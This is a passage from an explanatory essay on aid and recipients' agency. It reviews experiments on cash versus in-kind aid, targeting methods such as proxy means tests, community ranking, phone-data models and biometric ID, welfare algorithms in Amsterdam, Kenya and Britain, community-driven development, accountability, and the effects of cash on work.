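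The difference in Kibera also depended on people having to collect the aid in person. In Shapiro's experiment, where cash arrived by phone, about 2% of people refused it, while about 8% of those offered a programme didn't turn up. This suggests that any shame about cash is small enough for a convenient, private payment to overcome, though the comparison isn't exact because collecting chicks or attending a course takes effort and receiving a phone payment doesn't.

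Cash therefore isn't always the more respectful option, though these experiments don't show that food is. No one in Kibera could choose between cash and food, and four out of five people still collected the cash. Feelings about a first offer may also change with experience. In Ecuador, after six monthly transfers, people who had received cash were much less likely to want something different next time than people who had received other kinds of aid.

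### Small courtesies

Agencies can try to show respect in other ways. In his 2018 essay, Wein suggested letting people choose how often or where they receive aid, and hiring more staff from the communities that agencies serve. He and two colleagues later tested several such ideas.

Wein, Lanthorn and Fischer, in *A dignity framework for respectful development*, ran three experiments. American donors were unwilling to cover the extra cost to charities of treating recipients with more respect. Staff at American non-profits said they would accept lower pay, or serve fewer people, if it meant more dignity for recipients. In the third experiment, small acts of respect towards poor Kenyans did not increase their well-being, self-efficacy or generosity towards others.

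Wein and colleagues list using people's names and letting them pick an appointment time among the ideas that have shown no promising results, so an agency shouldn't expect such courtesies to change people's lives. But if everyone is entitled to respect, an agency should call people by their names whether or not this makes them more confident. The danger is that agencies will offer easy courtesies in place of changes that recipients would care about more.

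Wein and colleagues gave 70 academics and aid workers a list of 64 ways to affirm recipients' dignity. They then asked 251 Kenyans to choose the best five of the experts' top ten. The Kenyans' favourites were in-person meetings to explain how a programme was going, and support for community groups to speak up or protest about it. These were also the top two among respondents who had received aid themselves. Asking permission before taking photographs was among the least popular, though it still got considerable support.

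The respondents belonged to an online survey panel, and only 23% had personally received aid, so they may not represent the poorest Kenyans. No one has shown, either, that these practices would succeed where the smaller courtesies failed. Strikingly, though, respondents put more weight on information and the power to object than on better manners. An organised protest might force an agency to change a programme, while choosing an appointment time gives a person very little control over it.

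### Whether aid wins recipients over

Providers may also use aid to change what recipients believe. Governments have long hoped that foreign aid would win them friends. This is a concern for agency because people who depend on a provider may adopt its opinions. *Soft Power Through (Humanitarian) Aid* (Fajardo-Steinhäuser, 2025) tested this with about 2,450 very poor women in Pakistan.

A lottery gave 1,400 of the women four payments of about $25 each, enough to cover a family's basic needs for roughly four months. Women who got the payments ate better, could afford more medicine and scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on an index of mental well-being.

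Before receiving any information, only about a quarter of the women correctly named an international donor as the source of the money, and 39% thought it was the government. During the surveys, interviewers told a random selection of women, including some who got no aid, that the money came from an international organisation and that the Pakistani government had played no role. By the end of the first survey, about 80% of the women who were told this identified the donor correctly, compared with 36% of the others.

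The lottery and the random information together created four groups. The table compares three of them with women who received neither aid nor information.

| Outcome | Information only | Aid only | Aid and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says international organisations help Pakistan | +3.3 points | +3.7 points | +7.0 points |
| Says they help women like her | +3.2 points | +4.2 points | +8.1 points |
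| Believes in respecting all cultures and beliefs | No clear change | No clear change | +5.2 points |
| Index of views of the national government | No clear change | +0.08 standard deviations (borderline) | +0.13 standard deviations |

Views of foreign organisations improved, but 88% of the comparison group already thought that such organisations helped Pakistan. Aid without information improved these views only among women who already believed that the money came from abroad. The women therefore seem to have judged foreign organisations on what they believed those organisations had done, which is reasonable, rather than out of gratitude to the interviewers.

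The women's deeper values hardly moved. They became no more generous towards strangers from abroad, and no less likely to think that one group's gain is another's loss. Their political activity didn't change either. A few more women agreed to sign a public petition for women's rights, but this could have been due to chance. (No such petition existed, so the researchers misled women whose attitudes to aid they were studying.)

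It is odd that learning about a foreign donor would make women think better of their own government, especially when the message said that the government wasn't involved. Fajardo-Steinhäuser suggests that recipients took the donor's presence as a sign that the country had a future. Women who received both aid and information were more likely than those who received only aid to expect the political system to improve for women like them. But the difference between the two groups' survey answers about the government itself could easily be due to chance. A game with real money gives better evidence that the information improved views of the government. Aid recipients who heard about the donor gave more to a fund for government projects, though only about 4 rupees more out of 500, and the information did not increase giving among women without aid.

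Some women may have told the interviewers what they thought the donor wanted to hear. The interviewers asked for opinions soon after describing the donor, and recipients were still due payments at the time of the first survey. Fajardo-Steinhäuser found no sign of strategic answers among women without aid, but had no such test for those who received it. But women who were just being polite would probably have given more agreeable answers to the other questions too.

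Aid can have a more lasting influence when its message concerns a specific policy. In *Can Redistribution Change Policy Views?*, Baseler, Ginn and colleagues (2024) gave Ugandans cash and described it as a share of the aid meant for refugees. Recipients became substantially more supportive of policies to integrate refugees and stayed so for at least two years. Uganda does direct 30% of foreign refugee aid to its own citizens, so recipients learned something true about how the policy could benefit them.

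Aid can lower people's trust in their own government. *Strategic humanitarian aid, trust in Europe and support for authoritarianism* describes a survey experiment in Turkey in which European aid raised trust in European organisations among the government's supporters, but lowered their trust in the government as a defender of the national interest. Among the government's opponents, the aid increased scepticism about trade and reduced their use of foreign media. A donor that tries to win people over may not be able to predict what else its aid will change.

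Donors still have good reason to say who they are. The Pakistani women who thought the government was paying would have thanked or blamed the wrong people, and if a payment had failed to arrive, they might have complained to an office that knew nothing about it. Telling them the truth also won the donor some goodwill. Half of the women who heard about the donor also heard a passage praising international organisations. The praise made little difference, so donors can leave it out and just explain where the money comes from.

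## Who decides who gets aid, and whom the provider answers to

Few programmes can afford to help everyone, so providers need a procedure, called targeting, for deciding who receives a transfer. An agency usually collects data about households, uses the data to score or rank them, and helps those below a cut-off. It then checks people's identity, pays them and may hear complaints. A single failure at any of these steps is enough to exclude an eligible person, unless she can get the decision reversed.

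### How a score selects recipients

Governments in rich countries can usually look up people's incomes. That rarely works where most people farm or trade informally, so many governments use a "proxy means test", which estimates a household's consumption from things that are harder to hide, such as its roof or motorbike. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the number of low- and middle-income countries using such tests at fifty or more. In its simplest form, the score for household $i$ is

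$$\hat c_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik},$$

where each $x$ is a characteristic of the household and the weights $\beta$ come from an earlier survey that measured consumption directly. The household gets aid if $\hat c_i$ is below the cut-off.

In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods. Selected households received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The government's formula used 49 indicators and explained 48% of the variation in consumption. If scores and consumption follow a bell curve, a formula with that fit would miss about 37% of the poorest 30% of households.

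The actual result was worse. Out of every 100 households surveyed, about 35 were poor, meaning they lived on less than about $2 a day per person. The score excluded 18 of those 35 and included 12 that weren't poor. It missed 52% of poor households, compared with an average of 53% for all the methods in the experiment. Some of these errors may not be real, because surveys also measure consumption imperfectly.

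Errors of this kind are hard to contest. A family can ask for a correction if an official records a motorbike it doesn't own. But if the main earner has just fallen ill and the family still lives in a large house, every entry on the form may be right and the formula may work as designed, so this poor family has nothing to correct. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments rarely update the data and often keep the formula secret. When the pandemic reached Indonesia in 2020, the last full update was five years old.

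### Letting neighbours decide

In another third of the neighbourhoods, residents chose the recipients. A facilitator hung a string across the meeting room to represent a scale from poorest to best-off, and residents decided where to pin a card for each household. The ranking took about 1.7 hours on average and became less accurate as the meeting went on.

Residents misclassified about 33% of all households, compared with 30% for the score. The difference was borderline and came mostly from households near the poverty line. Residents were at least as good as the score at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues simulated a transfer of typical size and found no significant difference between the two methods in its effect on poverty.

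But residents liked the ranking much better. It produced 60% fewer complaints than the score, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Residents also seem to have had a different idea of poverty. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people with the same consumption. Their rankings were also closer than the score to how households rated themselves.

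In the remaining neighbourhoods, residents ranked everyone, but officials then applied the score to the lowest-ranked households and made the final choice. People there put fewer complaints in the box than people in the score-only neighbourhoods, but in interviews they were no more satisfied. This suggests residents cared more about making the decision than about being consulted, though they may simply have preferred the list that the full ranking produced.

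To test whether local leaders would favour their friends, the researchers randomly limited some meetings to a handful of leaders. The error rate didn't change, and leaders' relatives were less likely to be selected than other people with similar incomes. But only $3 was at stake, so leaders had little reason to cheat.

Sumarto and colleagues therefore looked at a programme worth almost $1,000 per household over six years. Residents saw a list of households that the score had picked and could add or remove names. In the $3 experiment, a household with twice the consumption of another had 59% lower odds of selection, and with the larger sum the odds were 68% lower. Residents again preferred choosing recipients themselves to relying on the score. During the pandemic, Indonesian villages allocated aid to over 8 million households through their own meetings. Poorer households were also more likely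 to receive this aid, though the difference was smaller, partly because people already on other programmes weren't eligible.

### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

When the pandemic began, Togo had no register of poor households and no time to build one. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital. To extend it to the countryside, the government, researchers and GiveDirectly used satellite images to find the 100 poorest districts, then trained a machine-learning model to estimate each phone subscriber's wealth from patterns of calls, texts and other phone use. The programme had enough money to pay 29% of people in those districts.

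*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the phone model missed 53% of the poorest people, compared with 59–78% for other methods available at the time and about 70% for a lottery. This comparison relied on a proxy means test to identify who was really poor. In a simulated national programme, with consumption measured directly, the phone model missed 50% and an up-to-date proxy means test missed 37%.

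The score was only one of the hurdles.

| Hurdle in Togo | Estimated share who passed |
|---|---|
| Being registered to vote | 83–98% |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Having used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% |
| Trying to register for the programme | 35–46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% |
| Getting a low enough score, among the poorest | 47% |

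About 40% of registered voters in the eligible districts tried to register, 72% of those who tried succeeded, and the model correctly identified 47% of the poorest. If these chances were independent, about one in seven of the poorest voters would have both registered and been correctly identified. Multiplying the figures this way would exaggerate the losses, because the same people often fail at several points. Others may also have benefited from a payment to someone in their household.

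An audit found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. However, only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. A government that audited only the model would conclude that its programme treated women fairly, even though many women could not easily apply.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing recipients for a $300 transfer in Bangladesh. The proxy means test identified 52% of the poorest 21% of households, a model using phone data 32%, and community ranking 26%, compared with 21% for a lottery. Community ranking did far worse than in Indonesia. It was more likely than the other methods to select widows, but it also poorly matched households' ratings of their own wealth, so villagers' different idea of poverty doesn't explain the result.

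Phone data can still be the best choice when a programme has little money and many people to screen, because surveying every household uses up funds that could have gone to recipients. The Bangladeshi study estimates that phone data would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes. That estimate is based on what households can consume and leaves out whether they can understand or challenge the decision. The phone model used 1,578 statistics, and a list of them would be little help to a rejected applicant.

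### Identity checks in Jharkhand

People can qualify for aid and still be unable to prove who they are. India sells subsidised grain through local ration shops, and some of it goes missing before it reaches recipients. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand made recipients confirm their identity with Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system, usually by fingerprint. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell during the reforms, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point.

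The fingerprint check didn't reduce losses on its own. It made collecting grain slightly more burdensome for the average household, and households that hadn't yet linked an ID to their ration card received about 10% less. Losses fell only later, when the government used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have and cut its deliveries by that amount. Many dealers no longer had that grain, so recipients also got less.

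The state also cancelled ration cards that it thought belonged to "ghosts", people who didn't exist. According to The Wire, a survey for the study found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute the more favourable reading of these results. They call the policy "pain without gain" and argue that the attempt to recover grain from shops was too short-lived to change that verdict. Muralidharan and his co-authors defend their interpretation. Since their study also documents the harm to recipients, the dispute is mostly about how much credit the reforms deserve for reducing corruption.

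A person whose fingerprint doesn't scan still needs food that day. A fallback that lets them collect their grain while someone else sorts out the problem protects them better than a right to complain later. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend providing fallbacks that work offline, and using biometric checks to improve recipients' experience before trying to save money. Fallbacks also make some fraud easier, which a government has to weigh against refusing genuine recipients.

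### Algorithms in welfare offices

Rich countries mostly know people's incomes, so they use algorithms to decide whom to check. Amsterdam spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a model meant to flag, without discriminating, welfare applications that needed investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points, and an employee checked each case it flagged. The city hired consultants and adjusted the model when early tests found bias.

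Amsterdam also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city went ahead with a live pilot anyway. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a journalistic investigation, found that the model was still biased in the pilot and no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. The city dropped the model in late 2024. The careful design didn't make the model fair, but because the city tested it and let outsiders examine the results, its failure was easier to see.

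Kenya used a technique similar to a proxy means test to set public health insurance premiums for people without formal jobs. Applicants answer questions about things like their drinking water, their toilet and whether they own a bicycle, and an algorithm then sets their premium, according to Lighthouse Reports. An investigation by Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues found that the government launched the model after consultants had warned it that the model was essentially unfixable and would overcharge the poor. iAfrica reports that the system appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and underestimate the incomes of richer ones.

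The Social Health Authority, which runs the scheme, defended the model in May 2026, arguing that it protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It also called proxy means testing "globally recognised best practice", according to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. But the method's popularity elsewhere doesn't show that it works in Kenya, and the Indonesian evidence suggests that large errors are normal. Errors may also do more harm in Kenya, because a family that the insurance model wrongly classifies as rich has to pay more or go without cover, whereas a family that a cash programme overlooks is no worse off than before.

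In Britain, a member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The government replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", but gave no figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the government was testing a model to pick claims for review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, with staff making all the decisions.

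Both statements can be true, because a review isn't a fraud investigation. But a human decision at the end doesn't undo the effects of being selected. A review takes time and may be stressful even if it finds nothing wrong, and a model that selects one group more often puts more of that burden on that group. A claimant who keeps her benefit has no adverse decision to appeal, so she has no obvious way to challenge her selection. Publishing the figures that the member of parliament asked for would at least let other people look for a pattern.

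### What makes a complaint useful

To contest a decision, a person has to know what was decided and why, and be able to reach someone who can change it. The Indonesian experiment met only part of this standard. Staff posted the list of recipients at mosques and food stalls, next to a box and a stack of anonymous complaint cards. People could use the cards to report poor households that the list left out or households on it that weren't poor. But the list was already final, so a complaint couldn't get anyone added to it. The researchers used the cards to measure satisfaction.

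Posting recipients' names makes mistakes easier to spot, but it also shows neighbours who receives aid. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, report that few people interviewed in rural Togo worried about the government or companies seeing their data, while many worried about their neighbours seeing it. An agency could instead tell each applicant privately what it decided and why, though neighbours would then be less able to point out someone it missed.

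Agencies sometimes keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and Blumenstock found that people changed how they used their smartphones once they learned what an algorithm rewarded. However, an algorithm adjusted to anticipate these changes did better, so secrecy isn't the only defence. Björkegren and Blumenstock think an unexplained model may be acceptable in a crisis, but that permanent programmes should explain who qualifies. Even simple rules can be hard to explain. Researchers in Nairobi had to find new ways to describe formulas that used fractions and negative numbers.

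### Community control in Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe

Some donors go further and let a community decide what to do with the money, an approach called community-driven development. They hope that this will produce more useful projects, and that practice in making decisions together will give women, young people and the poor more say in other matters.

The best-known test of it is *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by the economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel. They studied 236 villages in Sierra Leone, half of them randomly chosen to take part in a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). Each participating village received grants of about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household. Facilitators spent months helping residents form committees and draw up plans, and insisted on including women and young people. For example, one of the three signatories to the village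 bank account had to be a woman.

The money was well used. Villages built things like latrines, schools and grain-drying floors, and had more local trade. To test whether power had also shifted, the researchers gave all the villages new tasks after the programme. They offered vouchers for building materials that a village could use only if it raised some money of its own, and watched residents meet to choose between salt and batteries as a gift. Villages that had been through GoBifo were no better at raising money, and women there were no more likely to speak up at the meeting.

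The researchers had committed in advance to the outcomes they would examine. This mattered because they had so many measures that they could have picked some to show that GoBifo had transformed village politics, or others to show that it had made things worse.

A likely reason for the failure is that GoBifo's rules applied only to its own grants. Residents had a say in the project, but chiefs still controlled land and settled disputes, and nothing obliged them to consult women about either. Once the grants ended, residents had no more power over the chief than before, and he could still overrule them.

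Projects can also improve without wider participation. For *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2023), the same economists and Maarten Voors ran a competition for infrastructure grants. Villages that delegated the work to residents who had scored well on a short test did better than villages where chiefs stayed in control and villages that had been through the participation programme. This is a good argument for delegation if all that matters is winning a grant, but a skilled manager whom residents can't replace adds little to their agency.

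Community control can also give neighbours power over recipients. In a cash programme in Zimbabwe, villagers elected committees that checked who was eligible, helped hand out the money and monitored families. For *Social acceptability and perceived impact of a community-led cash transfer programme*, Skovdal, Mushati and colleagues (2013) interviewed 62 people, who generally called the programme fair and transparent. But only 24 of them were recipients, and another 24 were committee members or others who helped run the programme.

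Committee members also thought it was their job to check that families used the money "appropriately", and other villagers urged recipients not to waste it, though one man said people did this "in a nice way". But more than half of the households were supposed to receive cash without conditions, and a family that needs the committee's approval next year may treat friendly advice as a rule. The villagers gained control as a group, but individual recipients may have had less control than if a stranger had sent them the money by phone.

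### The accountability problem

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called it "exit" when a customer who dislikes a shop takes her money elsewhere, and "voice" when a voter who dislikes a government helps to remove it. Both work because the organisation loses something when people are unhappy.

Aid recipients often have little power over the agencies that serve them. They don't pay for the service, so an agency that treats them badly may lose no income, and refusing its help may just leave more for someone else. They also can't vote out its managers. Donors could cut its funding, but they live far away and mostly learn about its work from the agency itself. Even if an agency cares a great deal about recipients, they depend on its goodwill, which is the situation Pettit objected to.

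Asking recipients for their views doesn't make a provider accountable to them unless their answers have consequences. The Kenyans who forecast which message would work best, for instance, had no power over the programme's purpose. Agencies could give recipients a vote on some of the budget, or pay whichever provider recipients choose. A legal right to a payment, enforceable in court, also gives recipients some power over the provider, even when they have no other provider to turn to.

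Public benefits are different because recipients are citizens who can vote. But the welfare recipients whom Amsterdam planned to score were a small minority of voters, and few people choose a government because of how it calculates insurance premiums. Journalists and members of parliament can partly make up for this weak pressure from voters, as they did in Amsterdam, Kenya and Britain, if governments release the information.

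### Deaton's argument about taxes and aid

The economist Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that aid can also make a government less accountable to its citizens. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to pay, so they can demand something in return. If donors provide much of the budget, the government needs its citizens' consent less and has more reason to please donors. Donors can't hold the government to account in the citizens' place, because they don't use the schools and clinics, and they hesitate to cut off a bad government when the poor would suffer. The same reasoning applies to governments funded by oil, and would apply to one funded by the profits of AI capital.

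Deaton accepts that outside money for vaccines and other health programmes has saved millions of lives, and he favours help that doesn't pass through poor countries' governments, such as research on tropical diseases.

There is good evidence that taxation makes people demand more from governments. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city. Only 11.6% of owners there paid, compared with almost none elsewhere. Yet residents were about 5 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. Many people who hadn't paid must also have heard about the campaign, so being asked for money may have been enough to increase participation.

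But this doesn't show that aid has the opposite effect. For that, aid would have to replace taxes, or make people less interested in how the government spends them. Studies that compare countries have reached different conclusions. *The Curse of Aid* (2008), by Simeon Djankov, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, found that countries receiving more aid became less democratic. *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (2016), by Sam Jones and Finn Tarp, found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions overall. Such comparisons are difficult because donors often send aid to countries whose governments are already failing, and sometimes reward those that reform.

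Another reply is that many poor states taxed little and ignored their citizens long before they received much aid, so there was no strong bond between state and citizens for aid to weaken. Donors can also pay people directly. The foreign cash in Pakistan didn't make women less politically active or turn them against their government, though four small payments are weak evidence of what happens when donors fund most of a country's clinics for decades.

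Deaton's concern is therefore most serious where outside money pays for a large part of what the state does. Paying households directly keeps that money away from officials, but it doesn't fully address his concern, because a government can neglect poor people at less risk to itself if someone else is feeding them. An outside provider could reduce this problem by paying only if the government also contributes, but then recipients would lose their payments if the government refused.

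## Dependence, and what remains when aid stops

When critics say that aid makes people dependent, they can mean several things. Recipients might work less, lose skills they no longer use, lose other sources of what the provider supplies, or come to rely on help that someone else can stop. These don't always go together. A retired teacher does no paid work, but if her pension is a legal right, nobody can easily take it away. A farmer may work all day and still depend on the district's only charity for seed.

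| Meaning of dependence | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Working less | Recipients work fewer hours or earn less than similar people without aid |
| Losing skills | After the aid ends, recipients do worse at a task or in the job market than people who never had it |
| Losing other sources of supply | Farms, shops, charities or public services shrink or leave because of the aid |
| Exposure to the provider's decision | Recipients couldn't replace the aid in time if the provider stopped it |

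If recipients fall back to the level of people who never had aid, the benefits were temporary, but the aid didn't leave them worse off. Exposure is the hardest of the four to detect, because incomes and diets can look excellent until the payments stop. Working less isn't necessarily a loss of agency, since someone who cuts her hours to look after a parent may be doing what she wants.

### Work in poorer countries

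*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that cash discourages work. Most of these programmes were conditional, so the trials don't show what would happen if everyone unconditionally received enough to live on for years.

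The largest test of that is in rural Kenya, where GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages a basic income. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages, each adult gets about $0.75 a day for twelve years, enough for the most basic needs. In 80 villages, adults got the same payments for only two years, and in 71 they got a lump sum of about $500, worth roughly as much as the two years of payments. The other 100 villages got nothing. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

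The researchers surveyed households after almost two years, when all three groups had received about the same amount but only the twelve-year group expected much more. None of the groups worked less in total than villages without aid. People in the twelve-year villages did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and the net revenues of all businesses, including farms, rose by about half. Wages rose too, and workers from other villages seem to have filled the farm jobs.

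People in the twelve-year group became less depressed but also less likely to feel in control of their lives, which puzzled the researchers. Perhaps people recognised that a decision made elsewhere now determined much of their income, but the trial didn't test this.

The new businesses were also fragile. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that recipients lost the extra income from them during the COVID-19 pandemic, but still had somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than people without aid.

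### Work in the United States

A large American trial did find that people given $1,000 a month worked less than people given $50 (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024, figures revised January 2026). OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study. For three years from November 2020, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid the larger sum to 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 when recruited, and the smaller sum to 2,000 others. Participants' households had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

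| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Recipient's income, excluding the payments | About $1,800 a year lower (5%) |
| Share of recipients in work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Recipient's working time | 1.3 hours a week less |
| Recipient's and partner's working time together | 2.5 hours a week less |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer, compared with 7.8 months |

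The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. Other household income fell by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each extra dollar paid, so households still had 72 cents more to spend. The employment figure is less certain, because the fall was 2.3 percentage points in surveys alone and 6.6 in official payroll records. Payroll records miss some temporary and gig work, which may partly explain the gap.

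Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and although they became more interested in starting businesses, the number who started one did not clearly increase. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* argues that cash can give people more agency to make work decisions that suit their circumstances and values. That seems right for someone who can now turn down a bad job. But recipients reported higher well-being only in the first year.

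Recipients searched harder for work as the payments neared their end. After the payments stopped, the gap in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This is some evidence that recipients hadn't lost the ability to find jobs, though a moderate gap could remain. The team plans to study what happened next using data up to March 2026 (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*).

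An older experiment gives more reason to worry about lasting effects. In the 1970s, families in Seattle and Denver received extra benefits for three or five years. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (David Price and Jae Song, 2018) followed them for four decades and found that the adults earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the experiment than adults who had not received the extra benefits. Most of the difference appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, so earlier retirement is a more likely explanation than lost skills. The benefits also shrank as people earned more, which discouraged work in a way that a fixed payment does not.

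### Why the results differ

Cash lets people afford more time off, and it also lets them pay for things that make their work more productive. The second effect was probably stronger in Kenya, where few people could borrow much and a modest sum could stock a shop. Most American recipients who worked had an employer, and $1,000 a month did not raise their hourly wage.

The Kenyan trial also paid everyone in a village, so new shops had customers with money to spend. The American recipients were scattered across large areas around Dallas and Chicago, so their spending couldn't noticeably increase local demand. 85% of the Kenyan households had gone hungry at some point in the year before the trial, so they may have valued extra income more than extra leisure. No trial has tested these explanations separately.

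Even within the United States, the results vary. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024) also concluded that the pilots' average effect was consistent with no appreciable reduction in work. But many pilots paid less than OpenResearch's or ended sooner. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year, which gave people much less reason to leave a job. It had no significant effect on employment.

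### What lasted in Malawi

Aid usually has effects after it stops only if recipients have gained something that lasts, such as schooling, savings or a business. In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) returned to the young women in their Malawian trial more than two years after the payments ended. Among those in school at the start, unconditional cash had reduced marriage and pregnancy while the payments lasted. It also appeared to have more than halved HIV infection, though that result was borderline.

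All of these gains were gone by 2012. Marriages and pregnancies rose sharply once the payments stopped, and the women were soon about as likely to have married, been pregnant or caught HIV as those who had never received cash. Staff had regularly reminded them during the final year that the payments would end. But the women had gained no extra schooling or savings that could keep delaying marriage without the money.

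Women who had received unconditional cash also scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an empowerment index than women who had received nothing. The difference could easily be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, so it may not mean that the aid left the women worse off. There were also some signs of lasting benefits. Children born during the programme to mothers who received unconditional cash were taller for their age, though this comparison is difficult because the cash also affected who had children.

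Conditional cash had more lasting effects, but only among girls who had dropped out of school before the programme began. They completed about 0.6 more years of school than similar girls who received no aid, were 11 percentage points less likely to have married, and had 0.15 fewer children. But their earnings, consumption and empowerment were no higher. The programme did not offer unconditional cash to girls who had dropped out, so the follow-up can't show that the condition made their gains last. Among girls who were in school at the start, the benefits of conditional cash had also faded.

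### Assets, training and support

"Graduation" programmes try to give very poor households a lasting way to earn more. They provide an asset, usually livestock, along with training, some money or food to live on, and regular visits from staff for a year or two. *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor* (2015), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested this approach in six countries. A year after all support ended, participants on average still consumed more than similar households outside the programme. The results were weakest in Honduras, where many of the chickens given to participants died.

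In the longest follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (2021), Banerjee, Duflo and Garima Sharma found that the gains in India grew for seven years and were still there after ten. One reason was that participants moved into better-paid jobs, often by migrating, so the programme did not just tie them to their livestock. In Ethiopia, however, the gains were fading by the seventh year.

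The size of the asset seems to matter. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), by Clare Balboni and colleagues, followed Bangladeshi households that had received cows. Those whose total assets rose above a threshold grew richer, while those still below it tended to fall back into poverty. The support given with the asset may matter too. In a Ghanaian trial, giving people goats without the rest of the programme did not produce similar gains.

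Cash can also pay for assets. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes one-off grants of about $375 a person to groups of young Ugandans. Recipients earned more than non-recipients for at least four years, but by the ninth year the others had largely caught up. The difference reappeared among men in the twelfth year, during the pandemic, when recipients were better able to keep their jobs and income. GiveDirectly has an interest in showing that cash works, but it does report that the gains faded. It also cites unpublished results from Kenya, where recipients of its lump sums were spending about 12% more up to seven years later.

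### Food aid and local producers

A provider that gives away something local people sell can put them out of business. Food aid can lower prices, as it did in the Mexican experiment, but it is less clear that farmers grow less in response.

*Does Food Aid Really Have Disincentive Effects?* (2005), by Awudu Abdulai, Christopher Barrett and John Hoddinott, examined whether food aid discourages work in Ethiopia. Households that received aid appeared to work and farm less, but most of the difference disappeared once the economists accounted for characteristics such as land, education and location. Agencies send food to places where people are already struggling, so a simple comparison can make aid look like the cause of problems that came first. Cheaper food also helps many poor people. In *Does Food Aid Harm the Poor?* (2007), James Levinsohn and Margaret McMillan found that poor Ethiopian households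 mostly bought more wheat than they sold.

The evidence of harm is stronger for donated clothes, which traders ship from rich countries and sell. In *Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa* (2008), Garth Frazer estimated that imports of used clothes explained about 40% of the decline in African clothing production between 1981 and 2000. These clothes arrive every year, whether or not there is a local shortage, while emergency food tends to arrive when local farmers have little to sell.

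Cash should do less damage to local suppliers than donated goods, because recipients can buy from them. In Kenya, most of the growth in non-farm business was in shops. But other charities were less likely to be present in villages that got the lump sum or the two-year payments. Although these charities had not been a major source of money, their absence left people with fewer organisations to turn to.

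### The 2025 aid cuts

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign aid, and within days officials told organisations to stop work. The government soon exempted life-saving aid, but many programmes struggled to restart because they had lost staff or weren't getting paid. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government had cancelled 83% of programmes at USAID, the main US aid agency.

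The US had provided over 40% of the humanitarian funding that the United Nations tracked in 2024, so other donors would have struggled to replace it even if they had wanted to. Several were cutting their own aid. Britain, for example, announced in February that it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

Some reliance on the US was easy to overlook. FEWS NET, a US-funded famine warning system, went offline in January. Agencies that bought food with other donors' money had also used its forecasts to decide where to send the food.

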